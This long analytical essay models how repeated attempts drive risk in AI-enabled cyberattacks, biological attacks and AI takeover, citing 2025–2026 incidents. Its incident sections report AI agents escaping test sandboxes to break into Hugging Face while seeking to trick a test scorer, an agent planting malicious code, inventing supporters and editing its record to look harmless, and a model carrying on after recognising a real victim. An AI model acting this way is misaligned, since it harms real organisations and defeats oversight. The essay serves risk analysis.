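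Mythos Preview searched OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in about a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total. The runs found a serious flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the serious flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could know in advance which run would succeed. For someone who wanted only that flaw, the cost per success was close to $20,000, at least 400 times the cost of the successful run if the total was near its limit. By contrast, on Zero Energy, where every completed run succeeded, the median run cost only about three times as much as the cheapest.

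Finding one serious flaw in a thousand runs does not mean that each run had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance, because the researchers pointed each copy of the model at a different file, starting with the files that seemed most likely to contain flaws. The run on the right file may have had a good chance of finding this flaw, while most of the others may have had none. A second thousand runs over the same files might find much less, or might find flaws that the first thousand missed.

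Another test measured how often models could turn a given set of flaws into working exploits, meaning programs that take advantage of a flaw. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web-page programs, and Mozilla later fixed them all. Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment.

Carlini and colleagues describe Opus 4.6's success rate at such work as near zero, which is fair for a single attempt, but the model had already succeeded when given several hundred. If "several hundred" means 400, its success rate was about 0.5% per attempt, and an attacker would have needed roughly 140 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one exploit and 600 for a 95% chance. If Mythos Preview also made 400 attempts, its success rate was 45%, and five attempts would give a 95% chance.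 Success went from rare to routine, which matters most to attackers who can make only a few attempts. A test with ten attempts per model would probably have shown no successes for Opus 4.6 and four or five for Mythos Preview, making the ability seem to have appeared suddenly.

A larger test also shows a mixture of gradual and apparently sudden change. Anthropic runs its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and grades the worst fault from each run on a five-level scale, from a simple crash to complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, one at the third and none above it. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels and took complete control ten times.

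The counts at the lower levels thus a little more than doubled, while the count at the top level rose from zero to ten. But zero successes in 7,000 runs is consistent with a p of up to 0.04%, and ten successes correspond to about 0.14%, so the rate at the top level may have grown only about threefold. Zero successes in 7,000 runs also gives much stronger evidence about the older models than ten failures on a cyber range would.

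Defenders can run the same searches, and each repair removes a flaw from every system that installs it. These repairs add up, but they take time, and finding flaws has become easier faster than fixing them has. In April 2026, software maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found, partly because people checked serious reports by hand before passing them on.

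### What failure would cost against real defenders

In most of these tests, a failed attempt uses up only time and tokens. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders, little defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system watched for intruders and responded. These three tests therefore can't show how often an attacker would get a second chance.

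Zero Energy was also easier than AISI intended. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than planned, although they had no passwords. AISI had to switch off one built-in Windows protection, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was smaller than most and had no cloud services or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. However, AISI regards the results as a lower bound, because better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could improve them.

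OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off in these tests. A user of the public model would have to get past them, and OpenAI could ban an account after suspicious attempts. Downloadable models have no such protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but it complied after AISI asked again a few times.

Evidence from tests with defences is more mixed. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of Irregular's tasks on avoiding detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not succeed against fully hardened targets. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested AI agents on realistic networks. Some agents got past defences on individual machines, but they left warning signs, and results varied widely from run to run. Because of this variation, a single run is a poor guide to what an agent can do, and an attacker has a reason to try again. But each warning sign makes it less likely that the attacker can.

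Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and a chance d of alerting defenders who then shut the attacker out for good. Otherwise the attacker tries again, without limit. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is:

p / (p + d)

With p = 0.1% and d = 1%, the attacker has a 9% chance of success, whereas without defenders it would eventually succeed. If d stays at 1%, raising the attacker's chance from 5% to 95% requires p to rise from 0.05% to 19%, a factor of 361. For a fixed large number of attempts, the factor is 58. Defenders who learn from failed attempts therefore make the threshold higher and more gradual.

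The protection is weaker if the attacker can move to another company after being shut out. With ten similar targets and a 9% chance at each, the chance of at least one takeover is 61% if the defenders don't warn one another. Intrusions into real networks are a better guide than simulations to how often defenders share warnings.

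## AI attacks on real systems, 2025 and 2026

The owners of a real network may notice an intruder, lock it out and repair the weakness it used. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 show how far these responses protected networks against AI. In one case, spies directed the AI. The other three began as tests of hacking skill, but the AI agents went on to target real people and organisations.

| Case | Attempts or targets | Breaches | Who noticed |
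|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | About 30 organisations | A "handful" | Anthropic, after an unknown time |
| OpenAI's tests, 2026 | Tens of thousands of agents, about 700 of which joined the attack | Hugging Face, and accounts at other services | Hugging Face, within about two days of the agents entering its systems |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | 141,006 runs | Three organisations, in six runs | Anthropic, in July, although the earliest breaches dated from April |
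| AISI's tests, 2026 | 122 runs, ten of them with unsanctioned actions | No known harm | An outsider spotted the malicious code, and AISI spotted its agents within about three days |

### Thirty targets and a handful of breaches

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it links to the Chinese state was using its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the number of breaches only as a "handful". If there were four, the success rate was 13% per target, and at that rate the group would have had a 76% chance of breaching at least one of ten independent targets. The rate per attempt was probably lower, because the agents could make many attempts on each target.

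Claude did 80 to 90% of the work on its own, performing several operations a second at its busiest. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes on review. At that ratio, one person could run about two dozen attacks at once. However, Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to spend some of the time it saved checking its results.

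The group got Claude to help by presenting the attacks as legitimate security tests, but the sustained activity eventually led to the group's detection. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and notified the organisations affected. Because all the attacks relied on Anthropic, a single discovery could disrupt them all. A group that ran a downloadable model on its own computers would not have had this weakness.

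### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be persistent could exploit software flaws. Agents running these models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about the test's automatic scorer so that they could trick it into passing them.

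It is hard to say how many attempts the attack involved. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's own reconstruction of about 17,600 actions. Most of these failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Because the agents shared passwords and partial results in more than 70,000 messages and files, the result was closer to one joint success, and neither 700 nor 17,600 can serve as N in the formula for independent attempts.

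Part of the cause was that some of the test's tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Persistent agents with large token budgets responded to failure by looking for a way around the task, which led them to a real company. This risk is missing from the arithmetic of repeated attempts, which counts an impossible task as harmless because every attempt at it fails.

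OpenAI had two earlier chances to stop them. Agents took control of an internal server in late June. An alert on 27 June led staff to the test, but they let it continue. After the server failed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, cancelled the agents' passwords and blocked the weak points it knew of. It resumed the tests on 7 July. On 8 July agents began using another flaw in the same software to reach the internet.

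The agents entered Hugging Face's main systems on Saturday, 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from running commands in one small part of those systems to having administrator-level control in several places. Hugging Face reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it discovered the intrusion through a monitoring system in which language models sort real alarms from false ones. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

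OpenAI took longer to realise that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about its own servers started a separate investigation. On 20 July, 12 days after the agents had reached the internet, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

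Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords and keys. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets. But the agents had opened five customer datasets that seemed related to hacking tests and downloaded four private collections of the company's code.

A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud service, they used a mode that only simulates the result. Two days was soon enough to stop agents that were looking for test answers, but a saboteur with the same access could have deleted a great deal in that time.

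### Rare breaches in thousands of tests

The Hugging Face case prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into real organisations in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If every run had that chance of a break-in, a review of 1,000 runs would have had a 96% chance of finding none.

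The risk varied greatly between runs, though. A configuration mistake had left some test machines connected to the internet, although Claude's instructions said they were not. Four of the six breaches came from one scenario, where the invented target had the same name as a real company's website. The chance of a breach may have been substantial in that scenario and near zero in most others, much as a model's chance of success varies between programming problems.

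Claude used only basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. In one run it could not reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one. An attacker who will accept any victim can therefore succeed even if almost every target is secure. Claude stopped that run after concluding that the victim was real. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that the victim was real, but carried on.

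Anthropic found the breaches within a day of starting its review. The two victims it had managed to contact by 30 July had noticed nothing, even though in one scenario Claude had reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another run, Claude published a malicious program on a public site for sharing software. The site's security system automatically removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it.

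AISI had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July, while testing seven models on two cyber ranges. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

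In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for the code. An outsider warned publicly that it was malware, and a human maintainer refused to accept it. The agent then edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The technical report quoted by Willison (2026) adds that the agent briefly gained access to a computer environment belonging to a suspicious member of the public who was testing the code. That person had isolated the environment as a precaution.

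AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no real-world harm, but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because it depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

Newer models may be less likely to act this way. Of the three models in Anthropic's review, only the most recent stopped once it recognised a real target. Mythos 5, which published the malicious program, suspected that it was on the real internet but concluded that it was in a simulation. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are weak grounds for comparing models.

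More runs can also cancel out even a large improvement. Suppose an older model oversteps in 40% of runs and a newer one in 3%, independently each time. The chance of at least one such act in ten runs would be 99% for the older model and 26% for the newer one. The newer model would reach the older model's chance if it ran about 17 times as often. Such rates also measure only how often a model oversteps without being asked to, and are weak evidence of what it could do for someone who wants an attack.

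### How detection and repair change the next attempt

The formula for independent attempts holds p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, constant. Against real defenders, p changes because each attempt leaves evidence. Hugging Face, quoted by Forlini, noted that AI agents let an attacker test more paths and replace failed ones faster, but also give defenders more evidence to interpret. Whether that evidence helps depends on how fast the defenders respond.

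The 17,600 actions took place over about four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of opening a new route into the company, the attacker would have had a 15% chance of finding at least one within an hour and a 98% chance within a day. Hugging Face has since changed its alarms so that serious ones reach a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

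An opinion piece in CyberScoop describes a breach as a race in which attackers can spend money to move faster, while human approval steps slow defenders down. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. It switched to a downloadable model, which did in hours what would usually have taken days.

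The benefit of a repair depends on how much of p, the chance of success per attempt, came from the route it closes. Suppose p is 1%, divided equally among ten routes. Closing one route lowers p to 0.9%, and the chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts falls only from 95% to 93%. If one route accounted for nine-tenths of p, closing it would lower that chance to 26%. OpenAI's repairs of early July seem closer to the case with many routes, because the agents found another way out within days.

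Earlier attempts can also make later ones easier. On 19 July, agents running another unreleased OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier intruders had left on the company's server, and used them to regain administrator access. The agents in AISI's tests also reused one another's accounts. When attackers learn faster than defenders, p rises from one attempt to the next, so a calculation that uses the original p understates the danger.

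Other defenders can benefit if the victim reports what it found. The maker of the software that OpenAI's agents exploited has released fixes to its customers, and Willison points out that its release notes list eight flaws credited to OpenAI. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the outside investigators, calls the attack a "major warning shot".

But a published flaw also helps attackers wherever nobody has installed the repair. OpenAI's research machines had a publicly known flaw in their operating system, and on 19 July OpenAI's agents downloaded a ready-made attack for it and adapted it. Suppose a thousand companies share a secret flaw, and an attacker has a one-in-10,000 chance of breaking into each. The chance of at least one breach is about 10%. If publication leads 950 of them to repair the flaw but gives the attacker a 10% chance against each of the other 50, the chance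 of at least one breach rises to 99.5%. In this example, publication protects most of the companies but also helps an attacker who will accept any victim.

Failed attempts lower p only when someone notices them and acts. Many weaknesses are easy to repair but stay open because nobody is looking for them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found 14 of its users' passwords or keys in a public dataset that still worked when tried. The organisations in Anthropic's review that had noticed nothing had no reason to make repairs, so a second attacker would have had the same chance as the first.

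### What repair cannot undo

A company can replace a stolen password and rebuild a damaged machine, but it can't take back copied data. In the espionage campaign, the attackers extracted passwords, system details and internal data. Anthropic also saw signs that the attackers had passed their access to other teams, which banning their Claude accounts would not have ended. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI could restrict the models responsible, but the agents had already placed some of the private data they took in public collections.

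The first theft of a secret does most of the harm. If ten independent attempts each have a 20% chance of copying it, the expected number of thefts is two, but the owner cares about the 89% chance of at least one. Losses still add up across thousands of companies with different secrets.

How long the damage lasts depends on what the attacker took. A stolen password is useless once its owner changes it, so a theft noticed in time may do no harm. Medical records and weapon designs stay sensitive for years, so even a response within minutes is too late if the attacker has already copied them.

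## Biological attacks by many small groups

A group needs a laboratory, some skill and months or years of work to attack people with a disease. Unlike an attacker on a computer network, it can't make a thousand attempts overnight, so a large number of attempts has to come from many groups. The harm from one success also varies more than in computer crime, because some diseases spread from person to person and others stop with the people first exposed.

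### Aum Shinrikyo's failures

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive biological weapons programme yet discovered outside a government. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, counts only one other known case of its kind, the anthrax letters sent to American news organisations and the US Congress in 2001. The cult tried repeatedly to spread biological agents in the 1990s, but every attempt failed. Its chemical weapons did work, and in 1995 its members attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin.

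*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) examines both programmes and draws on interviews with leading members, some of them on death row, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, attributed the contrast between the programmes to the kind of skill involved. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he says that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes a feel that comes from practice. The cult's habits made things worse. Its paranoid leaders sometimes dropped the main project to pursue another weapon, and its scientists ate poorly, slept little and regularly took LSD.

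These conditions persisted from one attempt to the next, so the failures probably had a shared cause. Suppose the cult made ten attempts. If they were independent, ten failures would be consistent with any chance of success per attempt up to 26%, as on the cyber ranges. But if the cult lacked a skill that every attempt required, ten failures were hardly more informative than one, and another hundred attempts would probably have failed too. The failures are therefore weak evidence about how a group with an experienced microbiologist and steadier leaders would fare. Bleek also points out that the failures did not make the cult give up.

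### Many people with a small yearly chance of acting

Aum had the will to kill large numbers of people but lacked the ability. Many biologists are in the opposite position. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, asks how long a civilisation can last if many people are able to end it and each has a small chance of doing so. The model has two parameters. E is the number of people or groups with the means, and P is the chance that any one of them uses those means in a given year. Then:

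chance that civilisation survives y years = (1 − P)^(E × y)

This is the chance that N independent attempts all fail, where each person's year counts as one attempt, so N = E × y.

In one of Sotos's cases, 10,000 people have the means to carry out a biological attack and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so in a given year, which makes the yearly risk 0.1%. The chance of at least one attack reaches 1% after ten years, 5% after 51 years, 50% after 693 and 95% after about 3,000. If the number of people with the means grows by 2% a year, the chance reaches 50% after 135 years instead of 693.

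The figure of 10,000 people is a guess about the near future. Sotos counted about 1.56 million author names on scientific articles about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. Sotos argues that a few new discoveries could quickly give 10,000 such people the means. If a million people had the means, P would have to stay below one in a billion to keep the ten-year risk at 1%. Nobody has measured P. If it were ten times smaller, the waiting times would be ten times longer for a constant number of people, but with 2% growth the wait would increase only from 135 years to about 247.

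The model also gives everyone the same P. If one group with a 1% yearly chance of acting joined the 10,000 people in the example, the yearly risk would rise from 0.1% to 1.1%. This matters for AI because people who ask it for help with a weapon are not a random sample of the population. Aum did not count towards E because it couldn't make a working weapon, but a tool that enabled it to make one would have added a group with a very high P.

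Sotos argues that any spread in P around its average makes survival less likely, so the model gives the best case. This is true when P varies from person to person, but not when everyone's P depends on the same unknown fact, such as whether a civilisation-ending weapon is possible at all. Suppose P has a 10% chance of being one in a million for all 10,000 people, and is otherwise zero. The average is still one in ten million, and the ten-year risk is still about 1%. But the risk over a thousand years is only 10%, compared with 63% if P is certain to be one in ten million. The assumption of independence therefore hardly affects Sotos's warning about the next decade, but it is essential to the prediction that civilisation will almost surely end.

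### One mistaken decision among many careful ones

People can also cause a disaster while trying to do good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes scientists who have accidentally created a dangerous virus and must decide whether to publish. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, which makes it public despite the others' objections.

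In their model, N people each estimate the value of an action and go ahead if their estimate is positive. The action's true value is −1, so nobody should take it. Each estimate has an independent random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A person acts wrongly if the error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person acts is 1 − (1 − 0.16)^N, which is about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty. This can happen even if no one is reckless or biased, because the person with the highest estimate determines whether the action is taken.

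Real scientists read the same papers and consult the same colleagues, so their errors are partly shared. If half the variance in each person's error came from a common source, the chance that someone acts would fall from 50% to 37% with four people, and from 97% to 65% with twenty. Talking to one another would help only if it also corrected the shared part of the error.

The value of p is not fixed either, because people who know about the problem can be more cautious. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that under certain assumptions each of four people should act only if their own estimate exceeds 1. In the example, this would cut the chance that someone acts wrongly from about 50% to 9%. They propose a principle of conformity, under which people hold back from acting alone when others in the same position disagree. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points out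 that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history does not clearly support the principle. The principle also offers no protection against people who want to cause harm.

The two models also interact. Publishing a dangerous method gives the same help to every group that reads it, so one scientist's mistake could raise p for many attackers at once.

### Success in every step

A group that can attempt a biological attack may still fail. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the stages' probabilities of success, as they do for cyberattacks. If each stage has a 10% chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, the whole attack has a one-in-a-million chance of success. The next table shows how different kinds of help would change that figure, assuming 100 independent attempts by equally skilled groups.

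| Help with the six steps | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None, so each step has a 10% chance | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| One step becomes certain | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Every step rises to 20% | 1 in 15,625 | 0.6% |
| Two steps become certain | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Every step rises to 50% | 1 in 64 | 79% |

Perfect help with one step can at most remove that step from the product, while moderate help with all six can multiply p by thousands. With 100 attempts, doubling the reliability of each step from 28% to 56% raises the chance of at least one success from 5% to 95%.

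AI helps with some steps more than others. A language model can explain a plan, but it can't supply materials or manual skill. Anterola and colleagues argue that these physical and practical barriers currently limit p the most, and that better laboratory automation and design software are lowering them. They also warn that multiplying six small probabilities can make an attack look less likely than it is. If a step can succeed by any of three independent routes, each with a 10% chance, its overall chance of success is about 27%, not 10%.

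Groups can also repeat a failed step without starting the whole project again. If each try has a 10% chance of success and a group can try each of six steps up to ten times, it would complete all six 8% of the time, compared with one time in a million if a single failure ended the project. However, each retry uses up time and materials and gives someone another chance to notice. Groups also need to recognise which step failed, so advice on what went wrong may be more useful to an attacker than a good plan.

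The number of steps also affects who is most likely to succeed. *Who Should We Fear More*, a model of biological risk, finds that powerful actors are the most likely culprits when there are many steps, even though weak actors are far more numerous. When there are few steps, weak actors can quickly overtake them. For example, one state programme might succeed at each step 90% of the time, and each of a thousand small groups 20% of the time. With six steps, the state has a 53% chance of completing them all, and there is a 6% chance that at least one small group does. With three steps, those chances are 73% and nearly 100%.

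AI also helps some attackers more than others. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that lone actors mainly gain information from AI, while organised groups can combine it with their members' skills and equipment. Insiders can bypass the checks that stop outsiders. States gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but a small improvement in a strong programme may matter more than a large one in a weak one.

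### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that model part of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Participants received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and they could try each task as often as they liked. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

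The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Such a small difference could easily be due to chance.

But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

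The secondary results mostly favoured AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing human cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on that task and needed fewer attempts. When the researchers split the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis of all the tasks combined and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6 times, which includes both a modest harm and a large benefit.

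If AI made success 1.4 times as likely on each of three independent tasks, completing all three would be almost three times as likely. But a beginner stuck on the hardest task gains little from finishing the others faster. The same analysis estimated that AI made completing all three core tasks only 1.3 times as likely, again with a wide range. The trial therefore gives no sign that small gains multiplied into a large one, though it could not rule this out.

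If 6.6% of beginners can finish the core tasks in eight weeks without AI, a group of a hundred would almost surely include one who can. However, Hong and colleagues provided a working laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine them into one project. An attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials, complete the full tasks as one project, and avoid getting caught.

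The trial used models that are now more than a year old. Researchers from the non-profit SecureBio and the think tank RAND reread the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only thing that held the beginners back (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice on the old questions, but nobody has yet shown how much that would raise the success rate, because the newer models were not tested in a new trial with new participants.

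In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) also dispute the usual lesson from Aum. They argue that the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic laboratory skills, and that governments shouldn't rely on attackers' inexperience. The trial partly supports both sides, since most beginners failed even with unlimited attempts, but a few learned the core tasks in one summer without a teacher or AI.

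### Forecasts and developers' judgments

Estimates of the yearly risk depend on expert judgment because there are almost no past attacks to learn from. Anterola and colleagues note that researchers can check models of cyberattacks against outcomes, but not models of biological attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey that asked 46 experts and 22 skilled general forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to 77 experts and forecasters before the results of a wet-lab trial came out, and again to 65 of them afterwards. Their question also covered outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars in damage.

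| Survey | Assumption | Median yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | No special assumption | 0.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |
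| Parry and colleagues | No special assumption, before the trial's results | 0.3% |
| Parry and colleagues | No special assumption, after the trial's results | 0.2% |
| Parry and colleagues | A later trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |

Most experts in the first survey expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so on the same test by April 2025. Their forecast for that case implied a risk of 1.5%. Yet the median in the later survey was still 0.3%, and the trial lowered it. Either the respondents no longer believed that the test measured a dangerous ability, or the two groups judged the risk differently.

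The forecasters' median prediction for the trial was 27% success with AI, about five times the actual rate, and the virologists among them were less accurate than the general forecasters. Estimates of the risk of an outbreak also varied widely. Before the results, a quarter of the forecasters put it at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

A fivefold rise in beginners' success raised the median forecast only from 0.3% to 0.7%. That would make sense if beginners accounted for about a third of the original risk and nothing else changed. The rest could come from experts, states and laboratory accidents, which the question also covered, but a trial of beginners can't measure how AI would affect those sources. AI may also lead more groups to try. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges it likely or probable that AI-assisted planning will raise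 both the rate of attempts and their success rate. If both doubled, the expected number of successes would quadruple.

Developers classify their models by the kinds of attackers they could help. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It concluded that the later Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It also found, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and observed that the judgment depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human work.

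The thresholds can change, so a statement that a model is below the threshold can mean different things in different months. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that many models had already passed an earlier version of its higher threshold, if that version is read literally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated version.

Safeguards reduce the number of people who can get this help, though a filter that fails only once in a million queries would still fail often on a popular chatbot. Safeguards can also reveal who is asking. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). The five cases (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026) were not necessarily attempted attacks, since the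 same research can serve medicine or a weapon, but they show that trained scientists need to be watched as well as beginners.

### Attacks that spread and attacks that don't

Anthrax and sarin do not spread from person to person, so each attack harms only the people it directly exposes. The deaths are permanent, but the damage to society accumulates over repeated attacks, and governments can improve their defences between them.

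The harm from a contagious disease can keep growing after the attacker has stopped. If each infected person infects 0.5 others on average, one case leads to a total of two, including the first. At 0.9 the total is ten, and at 0.99 it is a hundred. If each person infects more than one other on average, the outbreak can keep growing until immunity, medicine or changes in behaviour stop it. A small change in how a disease spreads can therefore matter more than a large change in the number of attacks.

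Nobody can reliably recall something that reproduces once it has been released. Bostrom and colleagues cite Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 and expected little harm. Their descendants overran large areas of farmland. Sotos gives a closer precedent, in which a microbe preserved in a laboratory caused a worldwide pandemic and its descendants circulated for 30 years. Civilisation survived both, so a release can be irreversible even though people can still repair most of its effects and build better defences against the next one.

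In Sotos's model, every attack ends civilisation. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* instead estimates severity from past attacks with biological and chemical weapons, in which attacks that killed ten times as many people were about a third as likely. If this pattern holds for larger attacks, an attack has a one in a thousand chance of killing more than a million people and about a one in 70,000 chance of killing more than five billion. If there is one attack a year, and a death toll above five billion has a 10% chance of eventually leading to extinction, the yearly risk of extinction is about 1.4 in a million.

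If the yearly risk of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths is 0.3%, as the experts forecast, the same pattern implies a yearly risk of about one in 75,000 for an epidemic with more than five billion deaths. In Sotos's example, the risk that civilisation ends is one in a thousand. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about severity, and the data aren't enough to show which is closer to the truth. Past attacks mostly used agents that do not spread, so a contagious weapon might not follow the pattern.

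Even under this pattern, the average number of deaths depends almost entirely on attacks larger than any so far. If no attack could kill more than five billion people, attacks that kill more than a million would account for more than 99% of expected deaths. A long run of small or failed attacks would therefore provide little evidence about the average harm. It could still help defenders prepare, but Sotos ignores near misses and so leaves out this effect.

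## Attempts by AI systems to take power

An AI system could also try to take power for itself, against the wishes of the people who built it. If it gained lasting control over humanity, nobody could undo the result, so only the first success would count. Developers also make an attempt whenever they run an AI system strong enough to take over. They are attempting to run it safely, and they fail if it takes over. Since AI systems trying to seize power need to succeed only once, developers have to succeed every time.

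### The first critical try

Alignment is the work of giving AI systems aims that people can safely let them pursue. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that alignment has to work on the "first critical try". Researchers can test their methods repeatedly on weak systems, because a weak system that goes wrong doesn't kill everyone. He argued that they will eventually run one that could kill everyone, and that if their methods fail then, nobody will be able to learn from the mistake. He thought that with unlimited retries people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work, and he did not call the problem unsolvable.

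In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky restated the claim using two space probes as examples. NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when engineers sent it a software update in November 1982 to protect its battery. The update overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, and the engineers never regained contact. They had made the software replaceable so that they could correct mistakes, but this mistake cut off the contact they needed to correct it.

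NASA lost Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel and oxidiser probably leaked past a valve during its eleven months in space, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had experience from earlier probes, but ground tests could not fully reproduce eleven months without gravity.

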